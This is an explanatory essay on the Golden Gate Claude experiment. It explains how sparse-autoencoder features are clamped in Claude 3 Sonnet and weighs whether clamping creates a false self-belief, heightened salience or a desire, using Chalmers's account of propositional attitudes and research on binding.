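# Golden Gate Claude: does clamping a concept feature create a belief, salience or a desire?

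## How a feature is clamped, and what belief, salience and desire would each predict

Golden Gate Claude was an altered version of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that the public could talk to for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they had increased its strength. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's release announcement, the model then began to mention the bridge in its replies to most queries, even when it wasn't relevant, and would likely say it looked like the bridge if asked what it imagined it looked like.

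Clamping the feature may have given the model a false belief about itself, merely made the bridge very easy to bring up, or given the model a new goal that it pursued by turning conversations towards the bridge. The model's reply about its looks is poor evidence for a false belief, even though it sounds like one. To see why, we need to know exactly what the researchers changed and what each of these descriptions rules out.

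### The residual stream

Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current chatbots. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes a reply by predicting one token at a time. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token. A stack of layers then updates this vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers below. The numbers in a token's vector at a given layer are the model's activations at that point.

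The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, in which whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. They saw hints that some components delete information by reading part of the stream and writing its negative. An experimenter who adds something at a middle layer therefore makes it available to every later layer, though some of it may be deleted along the way. The addition also spreads to later tokens through attention heads, the parts of a layer that read from one token's stream and write into another's. In a model of this kind, they move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

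Clamping does not directly affect the layers below the point of intervention, however. Those layers process each token before the clamp is applied, and when they attend to earlier tokens, they use only activations from below the clamp. They therefore process a user's question exactly as they would without clamping. The clamp can affect them only through the model's output. Once the model has written "bridge", the word becomes part of the conversation, and the lower layers process it like any other word.

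### A dictionary of directions

We can't amplify the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up a single number in the stream, because the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which reports the bridge experiment, therefore looks for directions instead of coordinates. It starts from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If both are right, the vector for any one token is roughly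 a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set.

Their tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that they train on recorded activations. Claude's own weights stay as they are. The first layer, the encoder, takes the stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ of one token and computes a strength for each of $F$ dictionary entries:

$$s_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + t_i)$$

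Here $s_i$ is the strength of entry $i$, the vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ works as a detector for it, and the number $t_i$ sets its threshold. The maximum replaces any negative result with zero, so an entry is either silent or active to some positive degree. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector from these strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{d}_0 + s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

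Each of the vectors $\mathbf{d}_1$ to $\mathbf{d}_F$ is a column of the decoder's weights and marks a direction in the stream, while $\mathbf{d}_0$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(s_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + s_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + s_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

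The left-hand term penalizes bad reconstruction. Alone, it would let the autoencoder use thousands of entries for every token, which would explain nothing to a human reader. The right-hand term penalizes activity, with weight $\lambda$ (here 5), and so pushes the autoencoder to represent each token with few entries. This penalty includes the length of the decoder column because the autoencoder could otherwise keep the penalty low by making the strengths tiny and the columns huge.

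A *feature* is one of these decoder directions, together with its strength at each token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" means a direction whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to that bridge.

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose that location partly to save compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest autoencoder. About 65% of that autoencoder's features were dead, meaning that they were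 never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million live features.

Two limits of this dictionary bear on the question of belief. First, it is incomplete. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Failing to find a feature for "I am a bridge" would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the model can represent that idea. Second, the researchers trained the autoencoders on text that contained no conversations in the "Human:" / "Assistant:" format that Claude uses with its users. The bridge feature's label is based on ordinary text about the bridge, so it doesn't directly show what the same direction does on a token where a chatbot refers to itself.

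### Clamping, step by step

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. Clamping is a form of steering that holds a feature at a fixed strength whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues describe their clamping procedure in the paper's methodological notes.

1. Run the model up to the middle layer and take the stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ for a token.
2. Pass it through the autoencoder. The reconstruction, SAE($\mathbf{x}$), misses part of the original, and this missing part is error($\mathbf{x}$). By definition the two add up to $\mathbf{x}$ exactly.
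3. Overwrite the strength of the chosen feature with a fixed value $c$, keep every other strength as the encoder computed it, and decode again.
4. Add error($\mathbf{x}$) back, unchanged.
5. Put the result in the place of $\mathbf{x}$ and run the remaining layers.

The researchers clamp the feature on every input and at every token position, including the user's words, the markers between speakers' turns, and the part of the reply the model has already written.

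Why bother with the fourth step? Without it, the later layers would receive the autoencoder's approximation, which may lack up to a third of the variance, and nobody could say whether a strange reply came from the clamp or from the damage. With it, nearly everything cancels. Subtract the old vector from the new one and a single term remains:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - s_k)\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

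where $k$ is the clamped feature. In other words, clamping moves the stream along one direction, by whatever distance it takes to bring that feature from its natural strength to $c$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bridge feature never exceeded 5 on the autoencoder's training text and the researchers clamp it to 50. In a question about pancakes, the stream vector for the token "flour" consists of 0 units of the bridge direction, 4 units of a baking direction and a remainder that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct. The clamp adds 50 units of the bridge direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector for the token "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge" has 5 units of the bridge direction, 3 units of a direction for the word "bridge" in any language, and its own remainder. Here the clamp adds only 45 units of the bridge direction, since 5 were there already, so both tokens end up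 with 50.

| Token (invented numbers) | Bridge feature before | Clamp to 50 adds | After clamping | After adding 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flour" | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "Bridge" | 5 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

Templeton and colleagues would call this a clamp at 10×, because they measure strength in multiples of the feature's maximum on the training text. They typically worked between −10× and 10×. The encoder never outputs a negative strength, but an experimenter can write one in, which pushes the stream the opposite way. Clamping the bridge feature at 10× led the model to identify itself as the bridge. Near 100× in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over.

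Interesting effects require clamping the feature to strengths it never reaches naturally. The researchers suspect that this is because they move one feature alone. When the bridge comes up in real text, a whole group of related features becomes active together, so a single feature has to be very strong to make up for the missing ones. This seems plausible, though they did not test it. If they are right, a clamped model is in a state that no text would put it in, and analogies to a model that has simply read a lot about a bridge call for caution. Layers also normalize the stream before they read it, so a very large addition along one direction makes everything else in the vector proportionally smaller. This might be part of why extreme clamps produce gibberish.

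### Adding instead of clamping

Many steering experiments skip the overwriting and add the same vector to every chosen token. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives a recent formula for this, as a simplified version of Anthropic's method:

$$\mathbf{h}'_l = \mathbf{h}_l + \alpha\,\phi_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is again the decoder direction of feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is the largest activation of feature $i$ during training, and $\alpha$ is a coefficient the experimenter chooses. With the invented numbers above, $\phi_i$ is 5, so an $\alpha$ of 10 adds 50 units at every token. The experimenter can compute this vector once and store it, whereas a clamp has to run the encoder at every token, because the amount it adds depends on how active the feature already was.

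Clamping and additive steering do the same thing on "flour". They differ only on tokens where the feature was already active, which for the bridge are a tiny share of ordinary conversation. The choice of method should therefore matter little at first when the prompt has nothing to do with bridges. Once the model starts writing about the bridge, its own words activate the feature, and additive steering adds 50 to that activation while a clamp keeps the total fixed.

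Additive steering also doesn't require an autoencoder. The vector can be the difference between the model's average activations on a handful of texts that contain a concept and a handful that don't. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with feature steering on seven examples. The difference vectors did about as well in two, and in the other five only the features steered the model usefully. The comparison wasn't neutral, because they tuned the strengths by hand and chose only examples where feature steering had already worked. They say the difference vectors might do as well or better with more example texts.

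### What the later layers lose

In an unaltered run, the bridge feature is inactive on almost every token, and a strong activation means that the text there concerns the bridge. Later layers can use this contrast. Clamping removes it by giving the feature the same value on every token, so the feature no longer distinguishes tokens about the bridge from tokens about flour. Additive steering preserves the original gap of 5, although a gap between 50 and 55 may be harder to use than one between 0 and 5.

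With the feature clamped, the model can still distinguish text that mentions the bridge from text that doesn't. Templeton and colleagues found that the five most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" include four others, which respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Clamping the bridge feature leaves these four unchanged, along with the part of the vector that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. On the word "flour", the later layers therefore receive a very strong signal for the Golden Gate Bridge without the features that usually accompany it, and an unchanged signal for baking.

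The clamp adds the bridge direction to every token, so the user's "you" and the marker that opens the model's turn receive it just as "flour" does. In ordinary text, a word on which the bridge feature is highly active tends to be about the bridge. If the later layers apply that regularity here too, which a steering experiment alone does not test, they would treat "you" as a reference to the bridge, and the model would answer as the bridge. The sentence "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" could then result from the same general effect that puts a bridge in a pancake recipe, without any change specific to the model's representation of itself.

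### A concept is not yet a belief

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts from propositions and propositional attitudes. *Golden Gate Bridge* is a concept. *The Golden Gate Bridge is large* is a proposition, which, unlike a concept, can be true or false. On one standard view, propositions are built out of concepts. Believing that the bridge is large is a propositional attitude, a stance that a system takes towards the proposition. Desire, intention, supposition and credence (degree of belief) are also propositional attitudes.

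Each level adds something that the level below leaves open. Chalmers observes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Similarly, a system that represents the proposition that a war has broken out could believe the proposition or aim to make it true. These distinctions are most of what matters when deciding whether a system is dangerous.

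By this standard, the researchers who clamped the bridge feature wrote a concept into the stream. Fifty units of activation on *Golden Gate Bridge* do not specify a proposition such as *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* or *the user should go and see it*. Chalmers discusses the bridge feature and concludes that sparse autoencoders are better suited to studying concepts than propositions, since no dictionary could have an entry for every proposition. He also finds it not obvious from published work that the method captures attitudes at all. If the clamped model did believe or want something, the rest of the network must have supplied the proposition and the attitude.

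Chalmers reports a proposal from Feng and colleagues about how networks build propositions. When a model reads that Greg lives in Italy, the vectors for *Greg* and *Italy* come to share values in a special "binding" part of the space, which ties the name to the country. If Claude does anything similar, a clamp provides no such tie, because it adds the same vector at every token and so doesn't link the bridge to anything in particular. Some later layer would have to attach the bridge to the model. This is possible, since Templeton and colleagues found features that are plausibly part of how the model represents itself. Clamping one of them, a feature for dialogue and "assistants", to −2× made the model drop its assistant persona and answer more like a human. But the existence of these features doesn't show that any layer connected the bridge to them.

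We should not assume that all features are like the bridge feature. Chalmers allows that some may represent propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, and that some might even represent attitudes, such as the model's uncertainty. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on errors in code. When they clamped it high on a program without bugs, the model made up an error message. *This code contains an error* can be true or false of the program, so "false belief" is a far more natural description here than it is for a landmark feature.

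### Attitudes without minds

One may object that a language model has no beliefs or desires to begin with, so that the whole question is misplaced. Chalmers's way round this is to speak of *generalized* propositional attitudes, which he defines so that they require no mind. A thermostat represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and aims at 70. Few people would credit it with a mental life, and yet these two descriptions differ, and one needs both to explain why the heating comes on. "Belief" can accordingly mean a state that represents something as being the case and guides the answers and actions that depend on it, and "desire" a state that makes a system select means to an outcome and give up other things for it. Neither definition implies consciousness. (Whether some systems also have beliefs in a richer sense is a question that Chalmers keeps open, and partly a verbal one in his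 view.)

Chalmers surveys theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and most appeal to *information*, to *use*, or to both. On an information principle, a state represents the bridge because it correlates with the bridge's presence in the input. On a use principle, it represents the bridge because it causes processing and behaviour directed at the bridge. A clamped feature still has effects, but it correlates with nothing in the input because it is constant. Its past correlations may still determine what it represents, and theories that look to the conditions of training would presumably allow this. Only its effects can show whether the state now functions as a belief, a desire or neither.

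Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. Clamping doesn't change the weights, and Anthropic stresses that this makes it different from fine-tuning, which changes them through further training. So if clamping produces a belief, it produces an occurrent one. This would be a possible but strange kind of belief, since the experimenter renews it at every token and it ends when the clamp is removed.

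### What a self-belief would predict

If the clamped model believes *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, its answers should reflect that belief whenever they depend on what it is. It should give the height of the towers when asked how tall it is, explain that it is fixed to the ground when asked whether it can come to Paris, and deny that it is a computer program. It should also infer consequences of being the bridge that the question doesn't mention.

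The answers should also stay the same when the question is rephrased. Chalmers remarks that if an AI system stably gives the same wrong answer, this suggests a false belief, whereas an answer that changes with the prompt looks more like different judgments on different occasions. He discusses a language model whose weights researchers edited so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if it had that belief. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called ...", so the edit had changed only some of the answers that depend on the tower's location.

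The prediction about recipes matters at least as much. A man convinced that he is a bridge has no reason to mention the bridge in a pancake recipe, because the recipe doesn't depend on who the cook is. Likewise, if clamping gave the model a false belief about itself and changed nothing else, the model should give the same recipes, translations and proofs as before. A false self-belief doesn't explain mentions of the bridge in answers where the speaker's identity is irrelevant.

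Supposition is easily confused with belief. It is also an attitude to a proposition, and a model playing the part of the bridge will produce many of the same sentences as one that believes it is the bridge. Anthropic did not ask for any play-acting, but a model trained on fiction may slip into a character unasked. If the user sincerely asks for the truth, and something outside the game depends on the answer, a model that is pretending should drop the pretence, whereas one that believes it is the bridge should still say so.

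### What salience would predict

Salience is how readily a concept enters the output, whether or not it is relevant, true or useful. If the clamp changes only salience, the amount of bridge content in a reply should depend on how much the prompt leaves open. The bridge should appear often in a bedtime story, where most of the content is open. The product of 17 and 6 and the closing bracket in a line of code are almost fully determined, so the model should still get them right until the clamp is strong enough to ruin its output altogether. In a recipe, the ingredients are largely settled but the occasion for serving it is open, so the bridge should appear in the occasion first.

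Under salience, the bridge can also appear in any role, such as the speaker in one reply and a holiday destination in the next. If a model calls itself the bridge and then reminisces about driving across it, the contradiction counts against a belief but is consistent with salience.

The question of what the model looks like is very open. A chatbot has no body, so the clamp has no established answer to compete with, except whatever reply the model learned in training. Salience therefore also predicts that the model will say it looks like the bridge, so that reply can't by itself support a self-belief, even though it seems to be the best evidence of one.

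### What a desire would predict

Chalmers cites a classic principle that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in a way that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Anyone who claims that the clamped model has a goal should therefore be able to say which outcome it desires. Keeping the conversation about the bridge, for example, would call for different actions than getting the user to visit it.

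In an example from Anthropic's announcement, the model is asked how to spend $10 and recommends driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Either a desire or salience could explain this answer, because the question is another open one, and a model in which the bridge is merely salient would also answer it with the bridge. The two explanations are hard to separate in general because a chatbot acts almost entirely by producing text. If the supposed desire is to talk about the bridge, salience alone would produce the same talk.

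To tell salience from desire, we need a case where the steps that lead to talking about the bridge don't themselves mention it. For example, a model could be asked to choose between two tasks. The first is titled "Bridge maintenance" and ends the conversation. The second is dull number sorting, after which the model may choose any topic. If the bridge is merely salient, the model should favour the first task because of its title, whereas a desire to keep talking about the bridge should lead it to favour the second. The test could then add a penalty for choosing the second task, such as a worse score in a game, to see whether the model still chooses it.

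Persistence is weaker evidence of desire here than it would be in a person. If somebody returns to a subject after five interruptions, we infer that they care about it. A clamp acts on every token, so the model will return to the bridge after every interruption even without a goal. A change of method would point to a desire, for example if the user forbids the bridge's name and the model starts hinting at a large orange structure in San Francisco to bring the topic up anyway. Even then, one would have to check that the hints serve a goal, since a salient concept may well appear in paraphrase when its name is unavailable.

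### Mixtures

The clamp may have more than one of these effects. It may raise the salience of the bridge everywhere and, in some conversations, also create a self-belief. The balance may depend on the strength of the clamp, and it may change during a conversation as the model processes its own earlier replies. Suppose salience alone leads the model to write "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" in its first reply. The whole network, including the lower layers, then processes that sentence as it would any statement about who is speaking. Later answers may agree with it because language models tend to continue a text coherently. The result would guide answers about height and travel much as a belief does, even though the clamp didn't create it directly.

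In principle, one can test this by keeping the clamp on, deleting the sentence from the conversation, and asking about the model's height again. If the model goes back to calling itself a computer program, even if it keeps mentioning the bridge, the apparent belief came from the transcript. If it still gives the height of the towers however the question is worded, the self-belief reading gains some support.

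## Anthropic's first test, in which Claude says it is the bridge

The first report that a clamped Claude had called itself the Golden Gate Bridge comes from a single exchange. Templeton and colleagues clamped feature 34M/31164353, one entry in their dictionary of 34 million, at ten times its maximum and asked the model about its physical form. We need to know whether the feature tracks the bridge before we can use the answer as evidence about belief. If it tracked San Francisco in general, for example, the answer would need a different explanation.

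### What activates feature 34M/31164353

Templeton and colleagues print five excerpts from the texts that activate the feature most. In one, someone plans to reach the bridge before sunset; in another, a character in a dialogue names it; and a third describes another structure that people often compare to it. All five contain the English name, so we can't tell from them whether the feature responds to the bridge or only to the words "Golden Gate Bridge".

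The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. They also gave the model an image of the bridge. Because some features respond to almost any image, they discarded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature ranked first among the rest, ahead of two features for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. The autoencoder had trained only on text, yet the feature responded to the image, which matching English words can't explain.

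To measure how well the label fits, Templeton and colleagues drew roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from the autoencoder's training text and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score each one:

- 0 if the bridge is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1 if the passage has something to do with it, but only vaguely or in a distant place
- 2 if the highlighted words are loosely related to it, or words nearby are related
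- 3 if the highlighted words clearly refer to it

The strong activations all scored high. Weaker ones came from references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers checked some of the scores by hand. They picked this feature because it is easy to interpret, so its scores are weak evidence about the other features in the dictionary.

These scores measure specificity, which is how often the bridge is present when the feature is active. The researchers had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the bridge is present, and their only check of it was the one with the Wikipedia sentences. Specificity matters more for a clamp at a high positive value, because later layers can use strong activation as a sign of the bridge only if that sign is reliable.

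In the stream, the feature's direction is close to those of features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, the post that accompanied the paper, also lists the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* among the neighbours.

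Neighbouring directions overlap, so clamping one also moves the residual stream along the others. If the bridge and Alcatraz directions had a cosine similarity of 0.3 (an invented figure), adding 50 units of the bridge direction would move the residual stream 15 units along the Alcatraz direction. Later layers may therefore receive something closer to "the Golden Gate Bridge, and sights of San Francisco generally" than to the bridge alone.

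### Most of the activations are weak

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post by a researcher who had also trained sparse autoencoders, objects to the feature's name. The researcher estimates by eye from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are strong enough for the label to fit. At the median activation, Claude 3 Opus rated the bridge irrelevant to the text. The researcher compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that fits extreme cases but misleads about the rest.

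The criticism matters for some uses of features, such as shutting a system down whenever the "code error" feature becomes active. Weak activations of that feature often have nothing to do with errors, so this rule would cause many false alarms. A higher threshold would remove the false alarms but miss some real errors.

One commenter, who had written earlier work with the critic, replied that the size of an activation matters. Removing a feature's small activations does some harm to a model's predictions, but less than removing the large ones. The commenter suggested weighting each activation by its strength. In an invented example, 90 of 100 activations have strength 0.5 and nothing to do with the bridge, while the other 10 have strength 4 and refer to it. Those 10 are 10% of the activations but account for 47% of the total strength (40 units out of 85).

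Templeton and colleagues make a similar point, that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This holds for one feature at different strengths, but not across different features. On two prompts, they measured how much each active feature affected the model's answer and found a correlation of only 0.12 between a feature's activation and its effect.

I think the dispute over the label can be set aside for the clamping experiment, because it used very high activation, where even the critic accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge. But the experiment clamped the feature to ten times its maximum, and no text in the sample activated it nearly that strongly. Applying the label at that level is therefore an extrapolation, and the main evidence for it is that the clamped model talked about the bridge.

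Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes of the weak activations, including imperfect training of the autoencoder and interference between features. They also suggest that a feature's strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. If that is right, clamping the feature at 10× would give the later layers a false signal, on every token, that the bridge is present in the text, with more confidence than any real text has produced.

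### "What is your physical form?"

According to Anthropic's post, Claude was asked "what is your physical form?", to which it usually gives an answer like "I have no physical form, I am an AI model". With the feature clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…" (Anthropic's ellipses). The paper says only that the model "starts to self-identify" as the bridge.

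The question assumes that Claude has a physical form. Claude usually rejects that assumption, but with the feature clamped it accepts it and says that its form is the bridge. A question that doesn't invite this idea, such as which company made Claude or how many users it is talking to, would be a better test of whether the model believed it was a bridge.

Templeton and colleagues present the exchange as an example and don't report how often the model gave this answer, or what happened when they reworded the question, so we can't apply the stability test that Chalmers proposes for false beliefs. In the reply as the post quotes it, the second half agrees with the first, but it nearly repeats it, using the question's wording. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a belief produced both.

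Commentators still read it as a belief. VentureBeat titled its article *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. Anthropic's post is less consistent. It describes an "identity crisis", which suggests a self-belief, and in the next sentence a model "effectively obsessed" with the bridge, which suggests salience or a desire. Both phrases are more or less jokes, so neither is a good basis for a theory.

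### How a bridge could get attached to "I"

Clamping the feature added the concept of the bridge but did not link it to "I". Research on *binding* examines how language models connect concepts to the things they describe.

Take the text "Greg lives in Italy. Ana lives in Peru." A model that merely had all four concepts active could not say where Ana lives. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives each pair a shared label, the binding ID. The mechanism has three steps:

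1. On the tokens for entity $E_k$ (Greg, say), the activations encode both the entity and its ID, $k$.
2. On the tokens for attribute $A_k$ (Italy), they encode both the attribute and the same $k$.
3. To answer a question about $E_k$, the model looks through the context for the attribute with that ID.

In their notation, a function $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ determines the activations for an entity $e$ with ID $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ does the same for an attribute $a$. If one swaps the stored activations for the two countries, the model still pairs Greg with Italy, because it matches them by ID and not by position in the text.

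Suppose that in such a system the user's "you" has ID 1 and the word "flour" has ID 2. Since the clamp treats both tokens alike, the later layers would retrieve the bridge for whichever ID they looked up. A model in this state should call itself the bridge when asked about its own form, and it should also say that the flour, or the user, has the form of a bridge. If it called only itself the bridge, something other than the clamp would have to single out the speaker. This is a hypothesis, since Templeton and colleagues did not study binding, but it is easy to test.

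Chalmers's example of Greg and Italy draws on *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), by Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. A propositional probe detects a bound pair, such as Greg with Italy, instead of the two concepts separately. Researchers could use one to check whether the clamped Claude binds the speaker to the bridge before it starts its answer. Finding that pair would be far better evidence of a self-belief than the answer itself.

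One would need to know which tokens to probe. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an early probe of this kind for two models, BART and T5. In one of its tasks, a text begins by listing what several beakers contain. To find out what the model represented about the second beaker at the end of the text, the researchers averaged the activations on the eight tokens that had first described it, and a classifier picked the most likely contents. If Claude also keeps facts about an entity on the tokens that introduce it, the tokens to probe are the user's "you" and the marker that opens the model's turn.

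Failing to find the pair there would not be conclusive, though. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports the results of probing Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, as it read texts about objects in boxes. The final token's residual stream did not contain the state of all the boxes. Models may work out who has which property when a question requires it, without storing all of that information in one vector.

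The binding-ID account may also be too simple. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers nine models and ten binding tasks, and finds that models combine three ways of retrieving the right partner. One uses the pair's position in the context and becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle. The other two give a sharper signal: a lexical mechanism that uses the partner's own word, and a reflexive one that works like a direct pointer to the answer.

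None of these experiments involved Claude. They also concern pairs that a text states or implies, whereas Claude had read no text saying that it was a bridge.

### The slot explanation

A simpler possibility, which needs no bound pair, is that the question about physical form prompts a reply starting "my physical form is ...", and the strongest suitable concept completes the sentence. On this account, nothing in the network represents the model as a bridge until the model has written that it is one.

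A toy calculation shows how this could work. A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. With just two candidates, the usual wording and a bridge wording, the chance of the bridge is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,g-b}}$$

where $g$ is the lead of the usual wording and $b$ is the boost that the clamp gives to the bridge. Suppose that the boost is 8 everywhere, which is a simplification, because the later layers will not pass on the clamp equally in every context.

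| Slot (all numbers invented) | Lead of the usual wording | Chance of bridge wording, unclamped | Chance with a boost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My physical form is ..." | 6 | 0.25% | 88% |
| "My name is ..." | 12 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |
| "Add two cups of ..." | 14 | 0.0001% | 0.25% |

The same boost makes the model say it is the bridge in the first row but doesn't change its answers about its name or pancakes. The rows differ only in the size of the usual answer's lead. Questions about Claude's physical form are unusual, so training may have supported its usual answer to them less than its answer about its name.

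A transcript from the public version of the clamped model fits this rather well. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a user asked the model "who are you?". It said that its name was Claude, that Anthropic had created it, that it was "particularly fascinated" by the bridge, and that it had no physical form. So with the same feature amplified, the model denied what it had claimed in the paper. The bridge came up in the most open part of the answer, where the model described its interests. This is only one suggestive conversation, however. The question was different from the one in the paper, and the public version may have clamped the feature at a different strength.

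Templeton and colleagues also have evidence from Claude itself that the question determines which active concepts matter. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then clamped the active features to zero one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the right answer, Sacramento. The five most important features were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The researchers admit that they chose a somewhat favourable example.

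The same experiment counts against the crudest version of the slot explanation, in which the most active concept always fills the slot. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the Sacramento prompt, but it was among the five that mattered most to the answer. So in ordinary text, a concept's influence also depends on how well it suits the question. A bridge suits a question about physical form well because it is a large object with a well-known shape.

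When the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20× its maximum, the model alternated between racist text and disgust at what it had written. It called itself "a deplorable bot", so it still described itself as a machine. This multiple isn't directly comparable with the one used for the bridge feature, since each refers to a different feature's maximum, but the case shows that strong clamping need not replace the model's account of what it is.

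### Addition, code errors and the assistant

The bridge experiment is easier to judge when compared with others from the same paper. Templeton and colleagues also clamped one feature that responds to what a piece of code does, another that responds to whether code contains an error, and a third that responds to the presence of an assistant in a dialogue.

| Feature and strength | Input | Usual output | Clamped output |
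|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 10× | Question about physical form | It has none | It is the bridge |
| Addition, 5× | Code that multiplies 1 by 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Code error, 3× | Correct code that adds 1 and 2 | No error message | An invented error message |
| Code error, −5× | The same code with a misspelt variable | An error message | 3 |
| Assistant, −2× | "Who are you?" | An AI that Anthropic created | A person |

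The addition feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on a function called "bar" when the code defines it to add, but not when "bar" multiplies. It is also active when "bar" contains no plus sign but calls another function that adds. The researchers gave the model a function that returns the product of its two inputs and asked for the output with 1 and 2. Normally the model explained the code step by step and arrived at 2. With the addition feature clamped, it answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

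Salience alone doesn't explain the 3. If the clamp had only made Claude more likely to mention addition, we would expect words like "sum" or "plus" to appear. To get 3, the later layers have to add the numbers in the prompt. Several statements in the reply also depend on the same mistake, as we would expect from a false belief that the function adds.

There are still two reasons for caution. The clamped model gave its answer before its explanation, and having written 3, it may have described the function in whatever way made 3 correct. Also, Templeton and colleagues compare the feature to a "function vector", a direction that makes a model carry out an operation. The clamp might have made the model add without making it represent the code as adding. A test could separate these possibilities by asking only what the function does, with no output to compute. Larger numbers would also help, because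 23, the sum of 14 and 9, would be much harder to produce by accident than 3.

The code error feature activates on a range of mistakes, such as division by zero and a variable misspelt "rihgt", in Python and two other programming languages. It does not activate on the same misspelling in an English sentence. With this feature clamped at 3×, the model invented an error message for correct code. It claimed that Python cannot add an integer to an integer, which it can, but it quoted the right line of the program and got the types of both inputs right. The model read the program correctly except for whether it would run, and then made up a reason for the failure.

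The negative clamp had the opposite effect. Given the code with "rihgt" in it, the model normally predicts an error message. At −5× it printed 3, the result the program would have given without the misspelling. When the researchers added a prompt for a new line of code, the model retyped the whole function with the word spelt correctly, though they warn that this result depends on the exact prompt. The model may have noticed the bug and fixed it, but I find it at least as natural to say that it read the code as having no bug and copied what it read.

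The error tests are weaker evidence of belief than the addition test, because salience can explain them. The model was continuing a record of a programming session, and the next output was likely to be either an error message or a number. A clamp that makes error messages more or less likely would produce both results, even if the model had no view of whether the code works. Templeton and colleagues write that the feature can make Claude "believe" that correct code will fail. That may be true, but they did not ask the model, for example, whether the program was safe to run.

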